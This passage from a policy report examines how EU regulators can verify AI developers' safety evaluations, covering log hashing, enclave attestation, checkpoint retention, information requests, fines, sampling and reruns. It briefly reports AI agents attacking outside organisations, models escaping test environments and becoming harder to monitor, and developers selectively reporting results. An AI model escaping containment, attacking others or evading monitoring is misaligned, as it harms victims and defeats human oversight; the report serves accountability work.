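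A developer with many logs can arrange their hashes as a tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, and deposit only that one. To prove that any one of the Astra comparison's 108,436 transcripts belonged to the deposited set, OpenAI would need to supply at most 17 other hashes. Depositing a hash first could also improve the random samples that signatories of the Code now draw themselves. The AI Office could then choose which transcripts to sample by number, and the developer couldn't replace an awkward transcript with a better one.

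A developer can deposit a hash of a log before release because the hash reveals almost nothing about the log. But an outsider could work out the contents of a short file, such as one containing only a count of flags, by hashing every plausible number until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to each file before hashing and keeping the string.

### Attested evaluations

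A hash can't show which program produced a log. Attested evaluations address this with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for AI tests on Amazon's servers. It works as follows:

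1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The auditor and the developer check the enclave's signed statement, then send it the questions and the model's weights in encrypted form. Neither party sees the other's material.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
4. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
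5. When people later use the model in another enclave, they receive a signed confirmation that it is the tested one.

The last step would settle whether the developer tested the model it released, at least for customers served in this way. The protocol would also catch honest mistakes, such as accidentally deploying the wrong version.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, and compressed it to fit in the enclave. They sent it 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, which matches the cost of ordinary processors without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues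 expect graphics processors that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built that version.

Running the 54,218 tasks of the Astra comparison this way, at 10,000 tokens per task, would take one such enclave more than nine years for a single model. One graphics processor would take about a month. The calculation assumes a model as small as the one in the prototype. The largest models have to be spread over several graphics processors, which the technology couldn't do securely at the time of the paper.

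The design also has weaknesses that faster hardware wouldn't fix. Everyone has to trust the company that makes the enclave, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. A developer could try many versions of its model outside the enclave and bring in only the one that did best. The enclave also releases only the overall score, so an auditor who suspected that the grader was poor would have no transcripts to read. The test code could also output hashes of the transcripts, and the developer could keep the transcripts themselves for a later request.

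*PAL*M* (2026) applies hardware attestation to properties of large generative models. It also describes Atlas, a system in which enclaves attest the inputs and outputs of each step in a model's development. These attestations could help a regulator find out what changed between the version of Astra that Apollo Research tested and the one OpenAI released.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the model or the inputs, so it would remove the need to trust special hardware. According to *ZK-SR117* (2026), South and colleagues have proved a model's accuracy and bias statistics with such proofs, and another system, FairZK, has been used to prove fairness results for models with tens of millions of parameters. Leading language models are far larger. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports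 that such proofs require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

*Beyond Training* (2026) likewise classes the method as needing more research and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered it. For now, a regulator could reasonably expect developers to deposit hashes, which costs almost nothing, and could try attestation on small tests.

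### Which checkpoints to keep

Logs record what a model did in a test, but testers need the model itself to find out what it would have done with a better prompt. The weights tested may differ from the ones customers get. Testing takes weeks, and developers may keep training the model during that time, as OpenAI did after giving Apollo Research a near-final version of Astra. A company may also compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run. In the *Attestable Audits* experiment, the compressed Llama model answered 51.4 percent of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed one. The two setups also allowed different amounts of text, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

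A developer that wants others to be able to check its report should keep at least the checkpoints for every version it releases, every version behind a published result, and any version it tested with safeguards removed. Tests for help with biological weapons often depend on the last kind, because testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses every question. Deleting that checkpoint would remove the most dangerous version, but nobody could then repeat those tests.

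Models that served as tools in a test, such as the simulator and the monitor in the Astra comparison, belong on the list too. Without the monitor, a regulator could have people read the transcripts but couldn't check whether the monitor would give the same verdicts again. To run any of these models as before, the regulator would also need the system prompts, the classifiers and the software that ran them.

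For the same reason, laboratories keep samples of the substances they test, but only while the samples remain good enough to evaluate. Model weights don't decay, and they take up fairly little space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping it for ten years would cost about $4,800.

Running an old model for the public costs much more than storing it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Once a model is retired, outsiders can no longer prompt it, so they can't repeat a published test, try a new one or check a company's claim that the next model is safer. Anthropic lists restrictions on research among the downsides of retirement. Its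 *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process the company had announced.

In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz wrote at the time in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. Companies that publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, get a similar result without promising anything, because others can keep copies of the released version.

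Anthropic's promise to keep model weights would be of limited help to a regulator. It doesn't mention checkpoints that the company tested but never released or used widely, so it might not cover a version without safeguards. It also doesn't define "significant internal use" or give anyone outside the company access to the weights, although Anthropic says it is exploring ways to keep some retired models available. Anthropic's stated reasons for the promise concern users, research, the models' possible interests and the risk that models misbehave to avoid being replaced, and don't include checking safety reports.

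The promise also lapses if the company closes. A laboratory that closes must transfer its raw data to the archives of the company that commissioned the study and notify the FDA. FindLaw's copy of the rule as it stood in January 2025 has the same provision. An AI developer usually tests its own models, so if it closed, a government body or an independent trustee would have to take over the archive in place of a commissioning company.

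### Reasons not to keep everything

The most serious objection to keeping checkpoints is the risk of theft. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom argues that if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities in biological weapons, cybersecurity or improving itself, keeping its weights might be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the model could copy them outside the company. In that case, he thinks Anthropic should break its promise to keep them.

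The argument is even stronger for versions without safeguards. A developer can reduce the risk by storing the weights offline in encrypted form and splitting the key with a government body, so that neither can open the file alone, though this also slows legitimate checks. If even that seems too dangerous, the developer could let a regulator repeat the most important tests, then delete the weights and keep the logs, the hash of the weights and a signed record of the decision. This would preserve evidence for the old tests but rule out new ones.

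Logs of dangerous tests would attract thieves, but a developer can store them separately from the scores so that most staff can work with the results without seeing the answers. It could also delete the dangerous text after a fixed period and keep the score and hash of each run. An official could then still check the total score, but not whether the deleted answers had been graded correctly, so it would make sense for an independent grader to regrade a sample before deletion.

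Privacy law is a bigger problem for tests based on real work, such as the coding tasks in the Astra comparison, which may contain names and messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. Replacing names with codes before the test helps, but could make the tasks less realistic. A developer can also hash each part of a log separately, so that if it later has to delete a name, it can keep the hash of the deleted part and the rest of the log will still match the deposit. The regulation has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law, so an explicit duty to keep test logs would strengthen developers' position.

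Storage is a weaker objection to keeping these records. Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes, but its standard format takes about an eighth of the space of plain text. UK AISI reports that improvements since version 0.3.206 have cut the logs of typical agent tests to about a tenth of their earlier size. A company needs to keep only the checkpoints it tested or released, not every one it saves during training.

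Companies' lawyers may worry most about lawsuits, because any log can become evidence against the company. As a compromise, the laboratory rule lets FDA inspectors copy the raw data but gives them no right to the quality assurance unit's records of the problems it found. Staff can therefore criticize a study frankly without supplying evidence against their employer.

The same compromise would do more harm in AI. Internal criticism may be the best evidence against a company that claims SB 53's good-faith exception. If the law protected those records, an Attorney General could prove that a number was wrong but not that the company had been warned. A fixed deletion schedule would address the lawyers' concerns with less harm. A company that deletes all logs of a given type after, say, five years limits its exposure without choosing which evidence survives, provided it suspends the schedule when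 an investigation begins.

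## How a regulator asks for records

Because developers may lawfully delete most of their run logs, a regulator who doubts a published number has to ask for the right records while they still exist. The EU has the most detailed procedure for such requests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, adds rules on deadlines, secrecy and the time limits for fines.

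### The dialogue and the request

Before making a formal demand, the AI Office may choose to talk with the developer in a structured dialogue, according to the current text of the power in the European Commission's *Article 91*. This could help an official who doesn't yet know what to ask for, since the developer could explain which tests it ran and what it saved. But the dialogue also shows the developer which test the official doubts before any request obliges the company to hand over the records.

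A formal request for information can cover the documentation under Articles 53 and 55 and "any additional information" needed to assess compliance. Score files and transcripts mostly count as additional information, so the Commission must be able to explain why it needs them. If it asked for the score file behind Astra's 53 percent reduction in flags, OpenAI could object that a comparison on everyday coding tasks has little to do with its legal duties. The Commission could reply that the comparison concerns misaligned behavior and that developers must address the risk of losing control of a model. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the systemic risks.

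Article 91 prescribes five elements for the letter. The table shows how an imagined request about the Astra comparison might fill them in.

| Required element | Imagined example |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 91(1) of the AI Act |
| Purpose | To assess whether OpenAI evaluated Astra as Article 55 requires |
| Information required | The score file, with one row per task and model; every version of the monitor's instructions; a list of all runs started, including abandoned ones |
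| Deadline | Four weeks |
| Fines | A warning about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |

The reply the official receives depends largely on the wording of the third element. If the letter asked only how OpenAI compared the two models, OpenAI could answer with a description much like the one in the system card.

The Commission's scientific panel, a group of independent experts on advanced AI, can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The panel has to give reasons, and the information has to be necessary and proportionate for its work. The panel can't write to developers itself, so the Commission decides whether to send the request.

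The developer or its EU representative must supply the information. The developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. OpenAI, for example, couldn't excuse a missing batch of runs by saying that its law firm had chosen the files. If a file is unusable, such as a log that nobody can open, the Commission treats it as not received and gives the sender a reasonable time to fix the problem.

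### Deadlines and fines

The Commission sets a deadline for each request, as the Act has no standard one, and the period starts on the next working day. A developer that needs longer must ask before the deadline passes and give reasons, and the Commission has to consider whether the delay could harm its investigation. A delay might well do so if the company kept routinely deleting old logs in the meantime.

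Earlier requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggest how long companies get to respond. In March 2024 the European Commission asked eight large services, including Bing and Google Search, how they limited the risks of generative AI. They had about three weeks to answer the questions on elections and six weeks for the rest, according to the Commission's *Commission sends requests for information on generative AI risks* (2024).

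Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than 9 billion euros. Mondaq reports that this maximum applies to developers that ignore a request or give inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers.

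The maximum fine for deficient safety measures is the same as for a false answer to a request for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer that hid a bad test result to avoid a fine would therefore risk an equally large fine for the false answer. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and the size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

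Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If the Commission closes a case and later learns that it relied on an incorrect answer, it can reopen the case. This is useful for safety reports because their errors can take months to surface.

### Business secrets and the case file

The rules on business secrets govern what the Commission passes on to others, but they don't let a developer withhold documents from the Commission.

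After opening formal proceedings, the Commission can require a developer to mark every passage it considers confidential, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the developer has a week to object. The Commission can still decide to disclose the passage, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing it.

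The developer needs access to the case file to defend itself, because the file may include evidence from people outside the company, such as attack victims or evaluators. It gets access only after receiving the preliminary findings. Its own staff can then read the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer hires and names in advance can read the complete file, and they may not share it with the company. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. It can also make documents available only on its own premises, which would suit transcripts containing dangerous biological information.

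Anyone who volunteers documents to the Commission agrees that the developer's side may get access to them under these rules. An evaluator such as Apollo Research might hesitate to do so because it wouldn't want the developer to learn its tests. Limiting access to named outsiders reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Journalists and the public get no access under these rules. If the Commission found in its file that a figure in a system card was wrong, readers of the card would learn of it only if the Commission or the developer told them.

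### The first letters

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later. Mondaq dates the letters 29 August, which can't be right if Euractiv had already reported them.

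The Commission sent one set of information requests to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. The other set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

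The Commission didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* later reported that the safety questions had gone to all the large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Christoph, companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice can expect more requests than signatories and have to give more detail.

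As far as the Commission has described them, the safety questions asked how companies work, which companies can explain without supplying any test records. This is a reasonable choice for a first round, since the AI Office has to know which records exist before it can demand them.

Even a descriptive answer to a regulator has more legal weight than the same sentence in a system card, because the company can be fined for a misleading answer. An official who doubted a published figure could ask the company to confirm it and explain how it did the count. The company would then have to check the figure or risk a fine.

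### The questions about incidents

In late July, shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, Commission officials confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' attacks on outside organizations before disclosing them publicly. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 1 September, a Commission spokesman said only that the Commission was in close contact with both companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

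It is unclear when the first formal request about these incidents went out. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was already investigating both companies over them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. But Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mas explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November.

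The October reports were probably about the August letters. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects as in August. Five days earlier she had told the scientific panel that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, which would explain why reporters connected the letters with the incidents. In Lisbon in November she mentioned the August request and the new questions, but no request in between.

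The AI Office may still have sent a separate letter in October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the office wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI on the advice of the panel, which met on 9 October.

The word "investigating" in the October reports also may not mean that the Commission had opened formal proceedings, which it doesn't need to do before requesting information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes Virkkunen in November as saying the Commission could still start investigations, by which she apparently meant formal proceedings.

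In the November letters, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies' incident reports hadn't given the Commission a complete picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company in that position could answer honestly and still leave incidents out, so the Commission would also need to ask how the company had searched for them.

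According to Virkkunen, all recipients of the August safety questions had answered by early December 2026, and the AI Office was analysing the replies. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines. Mätzler reports that the AI Office had also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Tips received through these channels may prove as useful as the requests, because an insider can tell an official which file to ask for.

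Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others ask EU leaders to follow up the AI Office's requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. Staffing may limit this, as Christoph described the unit for the most capable models as small in May 2026 and cited a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030.

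### Whether a "simple" request binds

The title of the August letters matters because EU law elsewhere uses "simple request" to mean a request that a company may leave unanswered. The AI Office can send either a simple request or a request by formal decision about certain AI systems it supervises, such as those built by the same company as the underlying model. The DSA works similarly. Microsoft received a first request about Bing's AI features in March 2024. Two months later the Commission sent a legally binding request with a ten-day deadline, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024).

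| Type of request | If the company doesn't answer | If the answer is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request about an AI system | No fine, because answering is voluntary | Fine if the answer is incorrect or misleading |
| First request under the DSA | The Commission can demand the information by decision, and then penalize silence | Fine possible |
| Article 91 request, going by the text | Fine possible | Fine possible |

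The text of Article 91 suggests that the August letters were binding. It requires the developer to supply the information and doesn't mention simple requests. The EU amended the Act on 27 July 2026 and strengthened its enforcement tools, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the amended Article 91 still doesn't distinguish simple requests from binding ones. The rules on AI systems do, so legislators presumably knew how to make a request voluntary when they wanted to.

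However, the Commission chose the title itself, and a company familiar with the DSA could claim that it thought answering was voluntary. Article 91 requires the letter to warn about fines for wrong or incomplete answers, but not about fines for failing to answer, so the letter might not have corrected that impression. A court might then doubt that the company was negligent.

According to Euractiv, companies are legally obliged to answer a request, but if one doesn't, the Commission can send a new request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. On this reading, the practical risk of a fine begins with the second request. A company that ignored the first would gain a few weeks, which could be enough for its old logs to disappear.

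Large developers are unlikely to ignore the Commission altogether, so the rules on incomplete answers matter more for checking safety reports than the rules on failing to reply. Suppose the AI Office asked for all jailbreak attempts and the developer sent only the half it had counted. If the request was binding under Article 91, the omission alone could justify a fine. Under the rules for simple requests about AI systems, the Commission would have to show that the answer was incorrect or misleading. It could avoid that dispute by making its next requests binding.

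### Tests before release

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Most results in a safety report come from tests before release, so a broad reading of the exemption would prevent the Commission from obtaining much of the evidence.

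That reading is hard to defend for a model that the developer later releases. The documentation required by Article 53 has to cover testing, and the Commission could hardly judge it without asking about the tests. The Commission should therefore be able to ask about the test runs behind the Astra card, even though OpenAI carried them out before releasing Astra.

The dispute is about models that are still in testing or never reach the market, such as the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release.

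The Commission's statements are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that developers' duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. But an official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Perhaps the duties exist during testing, but the Commission chooses not to enforce them until something goes wrong.

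The official's position makes practical sense, but it depends on whether a model has affected the market, while the legal question is whether the model is on the market. The exception for testing in real-world conditions may not help much either, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, not accidents such as an escape.

The Commission has a better argument that doesn't depend on the status of the unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and Article 91 allows questions needed to assess "compliance of the provider". If a company can't contain a model in testing, the Commission has reason to ask how it protects the models it has already released. The companies could reply that the power applies to a particular model, since the article refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned".

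Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice, whose commitments include reassessing risks after serious incidents. Soares reports that Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested regulators examine whether the companies keep these commitments. The Commission already appears to treat some test incidents as reportable, since it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about models that escaped a test in May.

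No court has ruled on the question. A developer could seek a ruling by refusing part of a request and challenging the fine, but the question may stay open as long as companies keep answering. The uncertainty would do the most harm where a developer abandoned a model because of alarming results. The records of that model could show whether the developer's tests detect danger, but the Commission might have no right to see them.

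### How long the Commission has

The Commission can fine a developer within five years of the breach. If the breach continues, the five years start when it ends. Several steps restart the period, including a request for information, a request for access to the model and an invitation to a structured dialogue. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time while the case is before the Court of Justice.

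Suppose a developer that has signed the Code releases a model on 1 September 2026 and breaches one of its duties on that day only.

| Date | Event | Last date for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Release and breach; the Code's ten-year period for keeping descriptions begins | About 1 September 2031 |
| 1 March 2028 | The AI Office requests information about the breach | About 1 March 2033 |
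| 1 June 2032 | The AI Office sends a second request | About 1 September 2036, because the ten-year maximum cuts the new period short |
| 1 September 2036 | The Code no longer requires the developer to keep the descriptions | The period ends |

In this example, the Commission's time to impose a fine and the developer's duty to keep the descriptions end together only because the breach happened on release day. If the developer had left its documentation incomplete until it withdrew the model on 1 September 2029, the ten-year maximum would run until September 2039. For the last three of those years, the Commission could still impose a fine, but the Code would no longer require the developer to have kept the descriptions. A false answer to a request is a separate breach with its own five-year period for imposing a fine. If the developer in the table answered the first request falsely in April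 2028, the Commission could fine it for that until April 2033, or later if further requests restarted the period.

The developer in the example could have deleted the run logs on 2 September 2026, long before any of these dates, without clearly breaking a rule. The request of March 2028 would give the Commission five more years to impose a fine, but it couldn't recover deleted logs.

### Ordering a company to keep records

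Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation expressly lets the Commission order a developer to preserve records before requesting them. The DSA does let the Commission order large platforms to retain documents needed to assess their compliance. In December 2024, during the dispute over Romania's presidential vote, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks to elections. In January 2025 it ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of the year, including documents that didn't exist yet. A similar order, issued before testing begins, could require an AI developer to keep the test logs of its next model.

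The Commission could try to order a developer to keep records under Article 89 of the AI Act, which lets the AI Office take the "necessary actions" to monitor developers. But the DSA mentions retention explicitly, so a developer could argue that the legislature would have done the same in the AI Act if it had wanted the Commission to have that power.

The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings. The regulation gives keeping a model off the market as an example, but allows other measures too. However, the Commission needs preliminary evidence of a breach, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage, such as damage to health. An official who merely suspects that a benchmark score is wrong would not meet either condition.

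The request itself is the most practical way to keep a developer from deleting logs. Once the developer has received a letter that names particular logs, it can't delete them and still give a complete answer, and the fine for an incomplete answer can reach 3 percent of turnover. This protects only the records named in the letter, so the AI Office would have to send a fairly broad request soon after release, before anyone had found a reason to doubt the report. It could ask for a list of all test runs with the hash of each log, which would reveal later changes or deletions.

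The implementing regulation also mentions information that developers share in real time through a direct connection, and lets the Commission set the method and duration. This rule covers how information is sent and may not give the Commission a right to demand such a connection. If a developer agreed to one, the AI Office could receive test logs as the developer produced them, and would no longer depend on how long the developer kept its own copies.

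## Testing the records and rerunning the evaluation

Once the records arrive, a regulator can check them against the published report, read a sample of the logs and rerun the test. Each step takes more resources than the one before and can reveal errors that the others miss.

### Checking the records against the report

An official would start by checking that the score file reproduces the published number and contains as many runs as the developer started. This recount might have caught the small benchmark error that Anthropic later corrected in its card for Claude Opus 4.6. The official would also check that the published percentage is possible for that number of runs. For example, OpenAI reported a rate of 55.4 percent for Sol's attacks on a planted target. A score file with 50 runs couldn't be the source of that figure, because 50 runs can give 54 or 56 percent but nothing in between.

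Dates can reveal a different problem. If someone changed the score file after the release, the file may not contain the numbers the developer had at publication. If the grader's version is newer than the system card, the developer has regraded the runs, and the official should also ask for the original grades.

A recount finds copying errors and missing runs, but not faulty tests. It would probably have confirmed Astra's first HealthBench scores, even though they came from misconfigured runs. Someone has to read what happened in the runs to find that kind of fault.

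### How many logs to read

Nobody can read all 108,436 transcripts of the Astra comparison, so an official would read a sample. Suppose that a share p of the records contradicts the report, for example because the grader marked a harmful action as harmless. One record drawn at random agrees with the report with probability 1 − p, and n records all agree with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one contradiction is therefore

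1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of records that contradict the report | Chance of finding one in 5 records | Chance of finding one in 100 records | Records needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 41 percent | Over 99 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 63 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent | 10 percent | 2,995 |

The EU's Code of Practice requires a random sample of at least five records from each relevant evaluation. Five records would probably expose a grader that was wrong half the time, but they would miss an error found in 1 percent of records 19 times out of 20. An official who finds no errors in a random sample of 299 records can conclude only that fewer than about 1 percent of the rest are likely to be wrong.

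Rare misbehavior is much harder to find. If OpenAI's monitor had missed 20 harmful cases among Astra's 54,218 runs, only about one run in 2,700 would contradict the card. An official would have to read about 7,500 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. The formula gives a slightly high figure of about 8,100 because it assumes the same transcript could be drawn twice. At ten minutes per transcript, reading 7,500 would take one person more than 30 working weeks.

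The formula also assumes that the reader recognizes every contradiction. If readers notice only half of them, p falls by half, and the chance that 299 records reveal a problem affecting 1 percent of records drops from 95 percent to 78 percent. Readers are likely to miss contradictions in long agent runs, where the harmful step may be one command among hundreds.

An official can find more errors per hour of reading by choosing some records deliberately. In the Astra comparison, the best candidates are the runs the monitor rated just below level 3, where a slightly higher rating would have produced a flag. Another language model could also search all the transcripts and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Records chosen in these ways don't show how common errors are, because they come from where errors are most likely. That estimate requires a random sample, and even then it is rough. Three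 contradictions in 299 random records are consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 percent.

Random sampling doesn't help much if the developer chooses which logs enter the pool. If a team wrongly discards all its successful jailbreak attempts as technical failures, the official could read every remaining log and find nothing wrong. Before drawing a sample, the official therefore needs a list of every run the developer started.

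### What a rerun can show

Suppose a developer reports that its model completed a dangerous task in 24 of 200 attempts (12 percent). A regulator repeats the test and gets 36 successes in 200 attempts (18 percent). The regulator's rate is one and a half times the developer's, which looks like evidence that the developer understated the danger.

Chance alone can produce such a gap. The usual test pools both sets of attempts, which gives an overall success rate of 15 percent, and divides the gap by its expected random variation:

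z = (0.18 − 0.12) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.06 / 0.0357 ≈ 1.7

The difference is statistically significant at the customary 5 percent level only if z exceeds 1.96. If both tests had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 9 percent of the time. The rerun therefore doesn't show that the developer misreported anything.

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't clear the developer. If the true rates were 12 and 18 percent, two tests of this size would find a significant difference only about 40 percent of the time. The regulator can't add attempts to the developer's original test, but it can add them to its own. If its rate stayed at 18 percent, it would need about 550 attempts to reach significance. It should fix that number in advance, because testing until the result becomes significant makes it more likely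 to find a difference that isn't there.

The same caution applies to a regulator that reruns many tests. If it repeats 20 independent tests that the developer reported honestly, the chance that at least one result differs significantly at the 5 percent level is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^20, or about 64 percent. A single significant difference among the 20 is therefore a reason to repeat that test, but it isn't enough to accuse the company.

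A rerun can also miss misconduct. Suppose the true success rate is 15 percent and the developer runs the 200-attempt test five times but publishes only the lowest result, which will be about 12 percent on average. A rerun will typically give about 15 percent, which is too close to 12 percent to prove misconduct. The developer's job records would show the other four tests. A regulator that has both the records and access to the model can therefore catch errors that neither would expose alone.

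### Why an honest result may not repeat

Even a significant difference shows only that something changed between the two tests. The table lists the likeliest causes.

| What changed | How it could move the result | What the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| The model version | The developer has retired the tested version and offers a later one | Hashes of the weights |
| The serving software, which runs the model for users | Compression or a new limit on text length lowers the score | Answers from both setups to a fixed set of questions |
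| The grader | A stricter or more lenient grader changes the count without any change in behavior | The old grader's verdicts on the new outputs |
| The scaffold | Better tools help the model finish tasks it used to abandon | A run with the original scaffold |
| Elicitation | Testers have found better prompts since release | The original prompts and the new ones, side by side |
| The model's recognition that it is in a test | The model behaves better in the setup that looks more artificial | Remarks about testing in the model's reasoning |

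A regulator should first repeat the developer's test as exactly as it can and then change one thing at a time. If the developer published a score of 12 percent, and the regulator gets 13 percent with the original settings and 18 percent with a better scaffold, the developer reported its own test fairly but may not have tried hard enough to bring out what the model could do. That would matter under the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to describe their elicitation, but it wouldn't make the published score false.

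Different scoring rules can explain the entire gap between two test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what Astra could do, assuming that a model that refuses a task could have done it. This overstates the danger if the model was unable to help. In the rerun example, the two tests differ by 12 successes. If the regulator counted refusals as successes and the developer counted them as failures, 12 refusals would explain the difference.

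Martino Lena regards such decisions as value judgements, which developers present alongside technical details without marking them as choices. She argues that better access won't resolve them, since outside experts still grade against standards the developer set. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where these choices arise and have developers state and justify what they decided at each. Officials rerunning an evaluation would then know which rules to copy and which to vary. They still wouldn't know which scoring rule is right, though, and a company could give a plausible reason for almost any of them.

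### When the EU may run its own tests

The AI Office's power to rerun a test comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, which allows it to evaluate a general-purpose model for either of two purposes (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may assess whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk class, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, regardless of what the developer has already supplied.

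The condition on compliance tests shouldn't be hard to meet when someone doubts a safety report. If the developer has deleted its run logs, what remains can hardly settle what happened in the runs, so the deletion makes a rerun easier to justify. If the doubt is about elicitation, even a complete archive is insufficient. The developer's objection would be strongest if it had handed over complete logs and a recount had confirmed the reported number. The AI Office might then have to rely on the systemic-risk purpose.

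For either purpose, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. Article 92 doesn't require the consultation to happen at a meeting, but waiting for one could delay an evaluation by more than three months. The AI Office may also talk with the developer beforehand about its internal testing and safeguards.

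The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 sets out what access it can demand. The Commission requests access by a decision, which must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. The access may include:

- the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
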